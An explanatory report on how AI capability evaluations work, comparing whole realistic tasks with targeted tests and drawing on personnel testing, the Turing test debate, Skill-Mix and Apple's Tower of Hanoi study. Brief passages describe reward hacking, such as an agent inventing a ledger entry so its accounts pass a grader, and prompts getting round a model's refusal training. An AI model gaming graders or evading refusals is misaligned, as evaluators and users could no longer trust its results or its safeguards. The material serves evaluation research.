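# Measuring AI capability by whole, realistic, long tasks instead of isolated sub-skills

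## Two ways of testing what an AI system can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, examine the results, and infer how well it would do on similar tasks. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code before developers train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same model may draft a contract, repair a program and plan a chemistry experiment. Developers don't design these abilities one by one, so no specification lists them, and even the developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

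Developers test a model before they decide whether to release it. Several have published safety policies that require stricter safeguards if a model crosses a certain threshold, such as being able to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Forecasters extrapolate trends from test results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, point out that policy analysts, company leaders and organisations studying AI risk have all used one graph, from the evaluation organisation METR, to argue that capabilities are rising rapidly. They also want evaluations to give early warning, so that institutions can prepare for an ability while it is still expensive and rare. All of these uses concern work that the system has not done yet, so what can be inferred from a test matters more than the score itself.

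An AI system can be tested on whole tasks or on separate skills, just as a learner driver can. An examiner can sit beside the learner for forty minutes in ordinary traffic and see whether she completes the route safely. Or the licensing authority can measure her reaction time on a machine, quiz her on road signs, and have her park between cones in an empty yard. The road test combines the demands of driving, including some that nobody thought to list, such as noticing a cyclist while listening to directions. But it covers only one route on one day, and if she fails, the examiner may not know exactly why. The separate tests are cheap and repeatable, and they show where a weakness lies. But they depend on a theory of what driving involves, and a learner could pass all of them and still drive dangerously at a roundabout.

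### The terms

In an *end-to-end task*, an AI system does a whole piece of work, chooses the steps itself, and is judged only on the final result. For example, an evaluator might give the system a folder of invoices, bank statements and emails from a small firm and ask for a finished set of annual accounts. A *targeted test* isolates one ability that such work presumably needs, such as finding a single figure in a thousand pages, and holds the other demands fixed or removes them. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule, and can include either kind of item.

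A language model on its own only produces text. To open the folder and fill in a spreadsheet, it needs a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it. The model and harness together make an *agent*. Changing the harness can change the result a lot, so a score on the accounts measures the agent directly and the model only indirectly. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires using the same complete agent whenever a long task is compared with its parts. *Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, more tools, a bigger budget or extra training.

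The *grader* determines whether the accounts are right, and can be a set of automatic checks, another model, or an accountant. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. For example, if the grader checks only that the columns balance, an AI system can pass by inventing an entry that makes them balance.

A task is *held-out* if the system's training data does not include the task, its solutions, or close variants. *Contamination* is exposure to test tasks or their solutions before the test. For example, if the firm once posted its finished accounts on a public website, a model may reproduce them from memory and appear to be excellent at bookkeeping.

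A *long-horizon task* has many steps that depend on one another and would usually take a skilled person hours or more. In a year of bookkeeping, for example, an invoice misread in January would still make the totals wrong in December. An agent's *time horizon* is how long people take to complete the tasks that a statistical fit predicts the agent will complete at a given rate, usually 50%.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. In psychology, a "construct" is something like intelligence or troubleshooting skill, which testers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

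### What it takes to have a capability

In this report, a *capability* is what a system would reliably succeed at if given the task under stated conditions. A *performance* is what the system did on one occasion. A performance can overstate capability if the system succeeded by luck, or understate it if the instructions were ambiguous or the scoring software misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as an observation and makes a diagnosis only when a pattern holds across a group of structurally similar items.

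*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of probability. Let P(q) be the chance that a model solves task q within a fixed computing budget. If P(q) is below some tiny value ε, the model effectively cannot solve the task. If P(q) is at least some threshold δ, the model can solve it reliably. If P(q) falls between the two, the model solves it sometimes.

The mathematics doesn't determine the threshold δ, and the right value depends on how the result will be used. A coding assistant that is right half the time can be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but that rate would be far too low for an agent that pays a company's bills. For dangerous abilities, the threshold may be very low. An attacker whose model succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one success is enough if the attacker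 can recognise it.

Reliable success on a test is still not enough to show that a system has the ability being tested. A system might pick out forged invoices with 98% accuracy only because the forgeries in the test collection happen to be blurrier scans. A system that has memorised which invoices are forged could also score well without being able to detect forgery.

The conditional analysis of ability, a standard tool in philosophy, holds that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. In this sense, a sleeping pianist can play the piano, but a man who guesses a safe's combination can't crack safes. Applying the analysis to an AI model requires a notion of trying that doesn't presuppose wishes or intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task when being directed at that task explains it better than alternatives such as recitation, guesswork or a shortcut. Evaluators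 can check this by changing the input. The answer should change if they alter something that matters to the task, such as a figure in a sum, but not if they only reword the question. The blurry-scan detector fails this kind of check when someone rescans the invoices.

With that in place, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions, covering the prompt, the tools and the settings for generating text, under which its attempts reliably succeed across a suitable range of cases. The phrase "at least one set" means that failure under a clumsy prompt doesn't settle the matter. The restriction to attempts deals with memorisation, and it deals with refusals too. A model that its developers have trained to decline requests for malware may hardly ever write any, yet still write it competently when a cunning prompt gets round the training. On the conditional analysis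 it had the capability all along and merely seldom exercised it, which seems the right verdict for anyone deciding how well to guard it. (If the refusal were truly unbreakable, the verdict would look odd: there would be no way of getting the model to try.)

To test a system this way, an evaluator runs many cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. If nearly all the outputs are discarded, the remaining ones are weak evidence. The method suits two-digit addition better than annual accounts, because rewording a sum is easy, but it is much harder to tell which changes to a folder of three hundred documents are irrelevant to the bookkeeping. Few evaluators have the resources to run the whole job hundreds of times to find out.

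A harder case is a model that succeeds only after further training. Suppose an agent fails at the accounts under every prompt anyone can devise. Its developer then trains the model for an afternoon on fifty worked examples, and it succeeds nine times in ten. Strictly speaking, the original model could not do accounts, because training changes the numbers inside a model and so produces a different one. But fifty examples can hardly have taught bookkeeping from nothing, so success after so little training is decent indirect evidence that most of the ability was already there. If the model had needed as much extra training as it first received, nobody would draw that conclusion. There is no sharp line between these cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* examines a version of the same question, whether training by trial and reward gives a model new skills or sharpens those it has. In practice,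 the answer depends on what "under stated conditions" includes. A company that buys access to a finished product wants to know what it does as sold, whereas a regulator worried about a model that anyone can download and retrain should count an afternoon's training among the conditions.

### Samples and signs

The choice between testing whole tasks and testing separate abilities is much older than AI. Employers have long had to predict how applicants would do a job, and one method is to have them do a piece of it, which psychologists call a work sample. OPM's *Work Samples and Simulations*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, gives the example of an applicant for an administrative assistant job transcribing an internal memo. The usual alternative was a paper test of intelligence or a particular aptitude.

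In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell complained that their profession had come to use tests as "signs" of a predisposition to behave in certain ways, when it could have used them as "samples" of the behaviour itself. They thought past performance was the best predictor of future performance, so an employer should first search an applicant's record for examples of what the job requires, and set a work sample or simulation only where the record has none.

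*Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) reviews several explanations for why a sample might carry information that a set of signs lacks. One is that abilities interact. Suppose a mechanic's output depends on the product of his diagnostic skill and his manual skill. An employer who adds up the test scores will rate a mechanic who scores 9 and 1 the same as one who scores 5 and 5, but the products are 9 and 25, and having both mechanics repair a gearbox will reveal the difference. Another explanation is that real work brings out habits that aptitude tests don't measure, such as checking a measurement twice. A third is that the sample may pick out people who have done the job before, whether or not they have more aptitude. Employers may not mind that, but evaluators of AI have to, because a model's "experience" can include the very task on the test.

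With samples, it is harder to tell which abilities produce a score. In *Admission testing for higher education*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018) studied an entrance test for a Dutch psychology degree in which applicants read two chapters of the first-year textbook and sat an exam on them. The scores predicted later grades well, but the researchers unexpectedly found no relationship between the scores and cognitive ability.

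Educational testing has a similar distinction, which comes from Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, Messick (1992) contrasted task-driven with construct-driven assessment. Task-driven assessment starts from a performance that is valuable in itself and judges that performance. Construct-driven assessment starts from the knowledge or skill of interest, works out what behaviour would reveal it, and then chooses tasks that should elicit that behaviour. Task-driven assessment is enough for a client who wants one set of accounts. But anyone who concludes from those accounts that the system is good at bookkeeping is making a claim about a construct, and needs to justify it even if the task was realistic.

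Three years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* set out two main ways such an argument can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the ability. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the scores also reflect something other than the ability. This can make a test too hard, as when a wordy history exam penalises poor readers, or too easy, as when a musician has already practised the piece set for sight-reading. Contamination makes AI tests too easy in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues give an example of an AI test made too hard, in which web agents' scores fall because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website) blocks their way.

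Targeted tests generally suffer from underrepresentation and whole tasks from irrelevant variance, but Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment. Whole tasks can also underrepresent a field because they take so long that evaluators can set only a few, which may cover little of it. What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim being tested and is open to dispute. If a crashed spreadsheet program ruins the accounts, that is noise in a test of whether the system understands bookkeeping, but coping with the crash is part of the job when the test is whether the system can keep a firm's books unattended.

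### Who leans which way

Kapoor and colleagues, seventeen researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, lean towards long, messy tasks in real settings, which they call open-world evaluations. Their main complaint about benchmarks is that a task specified precisely enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train towards. They don't propose giving benchmarks up, since a handful of expensive trials can't be standardised or easily repeated. They see such trials partly as a way to discover what agents still can't do, so that others can build benchmarks around it.

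Peng and colleagues at Tencent lean the other way, at least when the aim is to explain a failure. They distinguish deployment benchmarks, which measure whether the complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, from diagnostic benchmarks, which use controlled comparisons to find out why it behaves as it does. They hold that neither can replace the other. A deployment benchmark has to resemble messy real use, while a diagnostic one needs situations that researchers can replay exactly with a single thing changed.

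An evaluator testing an agent on the firm's accounts would want both kinds of test. If the agent gets the accounts wrong, targeted tests can help show whether it misread the invoices, lost track of its instructions or didn't understand depreciation. If it passes every targeted test, the evaluator still has to test it on the whole task. According to Peng and colleagues, people in practice skip the diagnosis and conclude that an agent lost track of a long task when they have observed only that it failed.

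## The argument from a completed task to a capability

Suppose the agent hands over a correct set of accounts for the small firm. Most people would conclude that it could do another firm's accounts too. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The system completed the task.
2. It could not have retrieved the solution.
3. Neither luck nor a narrow trick would have been enough for a task this long and varied.
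4. So the system has an ability that reaches beyond this task.

The premises make ability the best remaining explanation of the finished accounts, but they don't prove it. A critic can attack the first premise by showing that the grader passed incorrect accounts, or the second by finding the finished accounts in the training data. The third premise is harder to check, because nobody can list all the tricks that might work.

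The third premise also treats protection against luck and protection against stored answers as the same thing. A long task protects very well against luck. If it has twenty decisions, each with four options and only one of them right, a system that guesses will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. But length alone does not protect against a stored answer. If the task is identical every time and the software always responds in the same way, a system can complete it by replaying a recorded list of commands, whether the task takes forty seconds or forty hours. To prevent this, an evaluator has to vary something, for example by using invoices from a firm that is new to the system or making the spreadsheet program crash at an unpredictable moment.

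### How much to conclude

The most modest conclusion is that the system would succeed on similar tasks, such as next year's accounts or the accounts of the shop next door. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the system succeeds. It is enough for a firm deciding whether to buy the agent, if the firm knows which tasks count as similar.

A bolder conclusion is that the system has the component abilities the task seems to require, such as planning or noticing its own mistakes. People want this conclusion because planning would carry over to work that looks nothing like bookkeeping. But, as with work samples, it is hard to tell which abilities produced the result. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) sets out how much of each capability every test item demands, then infers which levels of capability would best explain an agent's results.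 The estimates stay uncertain for capabilities that few items test and for capabilities whose demands always rise and fall together. If every long task in a collection needs both planning and careful reading, the evaluator can't tell from an agent's failures which of the two is weak.

Correlated scores don't show that a task requires a particular ability either. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that long tasks depend on persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on its simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. That correlation could be very useful for forecasting. But agents that are better at one thing are usually better at most things, so it would be high even if repairing software took no adaptability.

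The boldest conclusion is about mechanism, for example that the system contains a process for representing and comparing possible futures. Behaviour is weaker evidence for this conclusion than for the others, because very different mechanisms can produce the same accounts.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares drew a well-known inference from long tasks to a component ability. Any long plan keeps running into obstacles, he argued, and a system that wandered off towards something new at each one would never reach a distant target. So a system that reliably finishes long, hard tasks must keep turning back towards its target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and says he makes no claim about internal states. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that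 way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He adds that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for, though he admits he argues for this even less.

Readers who replied to Soares offered counterexamples. A chess program plans many moves ahead and wins against almost any defence, yet it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. A system that only answers questions might design a fusion power plant and explain how to manage the project without pursuing anything itself. One commenter pointed out that if a system proposes good strategies for any goal named in the prompt, users can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk require goals that are harder to change. Another thought that much depends on what counts as the system, because a model with no goals of its own may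 run inside a harness that keeps asking it for the next step towards some goal, and the combination does pursue that goal.

Soares's claim is safest where it is closest to true by definition. An agent that finished the accounts despite three crashes and a missing bank statement did stay on course during that job. But finishing the accounts doesn't show whether the agent would stay on course if its user told it to stop. An evaluator could test that by changing the instructions halfway through and watching what the agent does.

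### What one pass is worth

A pass is stronger evidence that a system has an ability when systems without that ability rarely pass. Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies her initial odds that the system has the ability by the *likelihood ratio* to get her updated odds. This ratio is the chance of a pass if the system has the ability divided by the chance of a pass if it doesn't.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a probability of 0.2 that an agent can do bookkeeping, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a capable agent would pass the task 80% of the time. If an incapable agent would pass by some shortcut 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 8, so a pass raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to 0.67. If a shortcut would work half the time, the ratio is 1.6 and a pass raises the probability only to 0.29, even though the agent's accounts could be identical in both cases.

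| Probability that the agent is capable | Shortcut passes 10% of the time | Shortcut passes 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one pass | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| After two independent passes | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| After one failure instead | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The evaluator needs nine independent passes on the leakier test to be as confident as she would be after two on the tighter one. Her confidence also depends on the probability she started with. If she had started at 0.02, perhaps because no earlier system had come close, one pass on the tighter test would have raised it only to 0.14.

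The table relies heavily on the assumption that the results are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the agent is capable, the first result carries no information about the second. Suppose instead that the 10% occurs because one incapable agent in ten has a shortcut that works on every task of this type, perhaps through a flaw in the grader. Such an agent is certain to pass again, whereas a capable agent still fails a fifth of the time. A second pass then slightly lowers the probability that the agent is capable, from 0.67 to 0.62. So an evaluator usually learns more from a second task with a different source, format and grader than from another of the same design.

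Evaluators rarely know the false-pass rate, but they can look for false passes by giving the test to systems that they know lack the ability. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this with an inference test. In one task, an output appears piece by piece, and the system judges which of eight candidate inputs produced it. The researchers tried one predictor that ignores the evidence and another that greedily picks the best match. As more of the output appeared, the first moved further from the ideal answer, while the second moved closer but never reached it. A system that reaches the ideal answer is therefore probably not using either shortcut. It could still be using one that the researchers didn't think of, and a task with a folder of three hundred documents allows many more unforeseen shortcuts than a puzzle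 with eight options.

### The Turing test and Aunt Bertha

Philosophers were arguing about whether completing a task demonstrates a capability long before there were AI agents to test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models have made the game much less interesting as a measure of progress. *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) reports that a *Nature* article credited them with killing it. But the dispute over what a pass would show applies to any test.

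A conversation is a tiny sample of what a thinking being can do, so the judge needs a reason to extend the result to everything else. According to Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay that first appeared in 1985, Turing's reason was that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Dennett called this the *quick-probe assumption* and compared it to testing whether a city is great by checking whether a visitor can, in a single day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will almost certainly offer much more.

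The city test works only if nobody is trying to pass it. As Dennett noted, a small town that wanted to be on the list could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent one cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test* makes the same point about machines. If a program written to track rats across a city passed the Turing test, that would be astonishing evidence of intelligence. A program designed to pass the test is more like a school whose pupils talk brilliantly about Mozart's operas, number theory and eighteenth-century France because they have studied nothing else. Preparing for a test can therefore raise the false-pass rate in the likelihood ratio even when the questions stay the same.

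Whether a completed task is evidence of a capability also depends on who judges it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), remarks that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

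Block wanted a counterexample that would work against any judge. He imagined a huge team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one side always replies sensibly, and to make the replies consistent they choose what his Aunt Bertha might have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge might say, so its success isn't luck. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

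No such machine could exist in practice. Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might use a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block accepted this because he was attacking the idea that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about the meaning of a concept.

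An evaluator, by contrast, wants to know about systems that exist, so the more worrying part of Block's paper for her is a suggestion he makes almost in passing. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might get by with a fairly small number of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the philosophical argument depends on an exhaustive table and shouldn't rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. He also denies that even the exhaustive table is obviously mindless. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, and McDermott sees no good reason to deny the converted version whatever mental states one would grant the original.

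### Shieber's reply

Before Shieber, defenders of the Turing test, including the philosopher James Moor in 1976, had argued that passing it was good evidence of intelligence rather than proof. Douglas Stalker replied that a pass is evidence of intelligence only if intelligence is the best explanation for it. He thought a better explanation was that the machine was following a particular computational procedure. It is hard to see how to rank "it is intelligent" against "it is looking up the replies" without assuming the answer.

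In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a judge can rule it out with near certainty. He models the test on the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions. Some chance of error remains, but it shrinks with every round. For instance, a bluffer with an even chance of surviving each round survives *k* rounds with probability 1 in 2ᵏ.

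Shieber first has to get from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. Imagine throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 land in the red, it's very unlikely that red covers less than half the board. Now let the board be all possible conversations, with red for those in which the machine would reply sensibly. Say that the machine has a general capacity if red covers more than a fraction t_l of the board, and that it passes if it replies sensibly in more than a fraction t_s of *k* randomly chosen conversations, where t_s is the larger fraction. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than

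exp(−ck), where c = (t_l − t_s)² / (2(1 − t_l)).

With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, c is 1/16. The bound is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. (For three hundred, the formula gives about 7 in 10⁹. Shieber's figure of 1 in 10¹⁰, printed both here and in the shorter *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), seems to be a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) A similar calculation shows that a machine well above the pass mark is very unlikely to fail through bad luck.

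The bound is loose for small samples. At twenty conversations it is 0.29, whereas the exact chance that a machine with a true success rate of one half scores above 75% is about 0.006. Establishing higher reliability also takes more conversations. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 111 conversations if the judge wants to establish a success rate above 50% with a pass mark of 75%, but 553 for a success rate above 90% with a pass mark of 95%.

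The expression exp(−ck) bounds the false-pass rate of the whole series of conversations. To find the probability that a machine that passed has the capacity, the judge also needs her prior, but with a false-pass rate of at most 1 in 10²⁷, almost any prior gives the same answer.

That deals with luck, but Block's machine does have the capacity, so Shieber needs another step to exclude it. A table of replies to the thousand conversations that the judge happened to choose would be small, but a table covering half of *all possible* conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the universe could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits if it stored one in every cell of the smallest size that quantum theory allows, and he generously rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of that number is roughly 670, so even a table as big as the universe would be too small for conversations with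 more than about 670 bits of unpredictable content. At about one bit per character of English, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's storage. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the critical length would still be only about 800 words. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, recalculated the critical length as 37 seconds of speech, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals would need to cross so large a memory.

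Shieber claims to have refuted only one objection to the Turing test and accepts that others might succeed. Still, the storage argument lets us infer something about a program's mechanism from its behaviour. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes how critics of John Searle, another philosopher who thought that a mindless program could pass, used this argument. A program that passes and is small enough to exist can't rely on the table, so to explain how it passes we would have to suppose that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a compact program would be conscious where a table with the same replies would not. For an evaluator, the argument supports the claim that there is *some* reasoning inside but doesn't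 identify which kind, so she can't use it to determine whether the agent that did the accounts has a planner.

### From conversations to AI tasks

Shieber's dartboard analogy works only if the darts land at random over the whole board. Nobody has a list of all bookkeeping jobs, let alone all software projects, from which to draw at random, so evaluators use the tasks they can find or write and are able to grade. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an agent's average performance on a fixed benchmark from its performance on the wider population of tasks. More attempts can make the estimate of the benchmark average as precise as an evaluator likes, but they can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A thousand runs on the same ten tasks provide at most ten independent samples from the population. The paper acknowledges that treating tasks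 as independent draws is itself a modelling assumption.

The questions also have to be secret. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics she knows the program handles well. The transcript looks like a genuine success, so it gives an outsider no evidence about the program's general capacity. A developer's video of an agent building a website has the same problem, because viewers don't know how many other tasks the developer tried first.

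Even random, secret questions can mislead if the system can get outside help. Block describes a man who knows little chess but plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. An agent with internet access could do something similar by posting its task on a forum and waiting for an expert to answer.

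The storage argument applies less well to long tasks than the sampling argument does, because it depends on the test being unpredictable, and a long task can be very predictable. Suppose an evaluator generates bookkeeping tasks from 50 templates, with 1,000 sets of figures for each. Each task might have 500 words of instructions and take several hours, but there are only 50,000 of them. Identifying one takes less than 16 bits, and a table of all the answers would fit on a phone.

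A language model isn't a complete lookup table, but it may still rely a good deal on memory. It can combine remembered fragments, common patterns and general procedures. If its training data contained thousands of sets of small-firm accounts, it may reproduce the usual layout, fill in the new figures and improvise where they don't fit. This is much closer to Block's small store plus a bag of tricks than to Aunt Bertha, and it doesn't need a memory the size of the universe.

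How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If such a patchwork succeeds at 75% of a thousand bookkeeping jobs actually chosen at random, the sampling bound still applies, and the agent would almost certainly succeed at more than half of all such jobs. A firm with ordinary books has little reason to care how it does them. The patchwork is a bigger problem for someone who infers from those passes that the agent can plan, or who gives it the accounts of a group with subsidiaries in four countries. Unusual jobs like that are rare in a random sample, so the agent could fail all of them and still pass comfortably.

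### Counting combinations

Another way to support the second premise is to draw tasks from a pool so large that the training data can't contain most of them. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) does this with short pieces of writing. It uses a list of language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and a list of fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping and duelling. Each test item picks *k* skills and one topic at random and asks a model for a few sentences on the topic that illustrate all *k* skills. A list of a thousand skills would give more than 10¹⁰ sets of four and more than 10¹² sets of five, so most combinations should be new to the model even though each skill is familiar.

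A short calculation shows why some combinations should be new. Let p_s be the average share of training passages that show a given skill, p_t the average share that touch on a given topic, and L the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular combination of k skills and one topic appears about p_sᵏ × p_t × L times. When that number is well below 1, it is also roughly the largest share of combinations that the training text could contain. So if the model succeeds on a share α of random combinations, and α is more than 1.5 times that number, over a third of the combinations it succeeds on must be absent from the training text.

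Using an open collection of web text called RedPajama, and leaving out the most common skills, Yu and colleagues estimated that p_s was at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰. At these limits, an average combination of five skills would have appeared 0.07 times, and an average combination of six 0.001 times. An average combination of four would have appeared 4.7 times, so the argument doesn't work for four skills. GPT-4, the best model they tested, succeeded on about 12% of combinations of five skills, just above the required 10.5%, and about 8% of combinations of six, far above the required 0.15%. These scores are now out of date, but they illustrate the calculation.

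The result for five skills is fragile. It would fail if the average skill were a tenth more common than estimated, or if the training text were twice as large. GPT-4's training data are secret, so RedPajama is only a stand-in. The assumption that skills occur independently is also doubtful, and Yu and colleagues were able to check it only for pairs of skills. Logic textbooks discuss many fallacies side by side, which would make some sets much more common than the formula implies. The result for six skills is much more robust, and would fail only if the combined effect of extra text and clustering raised the count about fiftyfold.

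If a combination is certainly new, the model can't have copied a whole answer, but it could still have followed a routine, such as writing one clause for each skill and joining them up. In preliminary tests, Yu and colleagues found that training a model on examples of the exercise improved its scores somewhat. They also worked out that a fairly small set of published prompts would reveal the complete lists of skills and topics, so they released only a tenth of each. For the first premise, they relied mainly on models as graders, with people spot-checking, and noticed that the graders tended to give overly high scores to models from their own family.

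The counting argument is hardest to apply to the long, realistic tasks that evaluators most want to use, because the demands of real work come in familiar combinations. A website that needs a database usually needs a login page too, and thousands of public projects have both. The number of possible combinations is therefore a poor guide to how many are new to the system. Evaluators can instead choose combinations at random, as Yu and colleagues did, but then many of the tasks will be ones nobody would ever need done.

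## Tests aimed at one hypothesised ability

Suppose the agent gets the firm's accounts wrong, and the evaluator suspects that it loses figures when there are too many documents. To test this, she picks a question that the agent answers correctly from a single page, such as what the firm paid for its van. She then puts that page among ten, a hundred and a thousand others, and asks the same question each time. If accuracy falls from 99% to 70% as she adds pages, the number of documents is probably part of the problem, because she changed nothing else.

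In a targeted test, the tester generally names a mechanism, varies one factor while holding everything else fixed, and compares the results. The 70% would mean little without the 99% on a single page, since the agent might just be bad at reading invoices.

The controls a test needs depend on the suspected cause of failure. Peng and colleagues list three reasons why an agent might do worse on longer tasks, and a control for each. First, ordinary errors may have more chances to occur. If so, multiplying the success rates of the separate stages should predict the overall result. Second, longer tasks may contain harder steps. If so, the drop should disappear once the steps are matched for difficulty. Third, earlier work may make later work harder. If so, the agent should do better when an experimenter clears or repairs the history.

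A program can generate thousands of fresh items for such a test overnight, so the estimates are precise and the model can't have memorised the answers. The results also suggest remedies, since a developer who learns that the agent misses figures in large piles of documents can give it the documents in batches.

Targeted tests can mislead in three ways, though. First, the evaluator may have named the wrong ability. If the accounts went wrong because the agent misunderstood depreciation, a perfect score on finding figures won't help. Second, the test may measure something other than the ability she named. If the thousand extra pages include invoices for two other vans, a wrong answer may come from confusing the vans rather than from the number of pages. Third, like the learner driver, an agent may pass a test of every part and still fail the whole task, for example by skipping the final check.

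### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute over a targeted test began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They wanted to know whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could reason in a general way or mostly matched familiar patterns. Mathematics benchmarks couldn't settle the question. People did better on the 2025 edition of one school competition than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into the training data.

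So they used four puzzles whose size they could increase in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

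The models had to write out the complete list of moves without tools, and a simulator checked every move. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. For all five reasoning models, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks. Near the size at which they failed, they also wrote less working, although they were well under the length limit. They failed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

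*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, raises two main objections. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Apple had scored models as failing those puzzles. Second, a long Hanoi solution may not fit within the output limit. Each move takes about ten tokens (short pieces of words), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. In one replication, a model had stopped partway with a note that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he acknowledged running too few trials for a reliable estimate.

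The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and Apple's revised paper drops River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. It adds that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about space is weaker. Models failed several disks short of the limit, as Lawsen himself notes, so he has to assume they cut their answers short well before they needed to. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, when the models still had space left.

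Asking for a program changes which ability is being tested. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could produce one from memory, and a correct program doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. This argument is a fair defence of the puzzle as a test of unaided step-by-step work, but a program would be enough for someone who needed a fifteen-disk tower moved.

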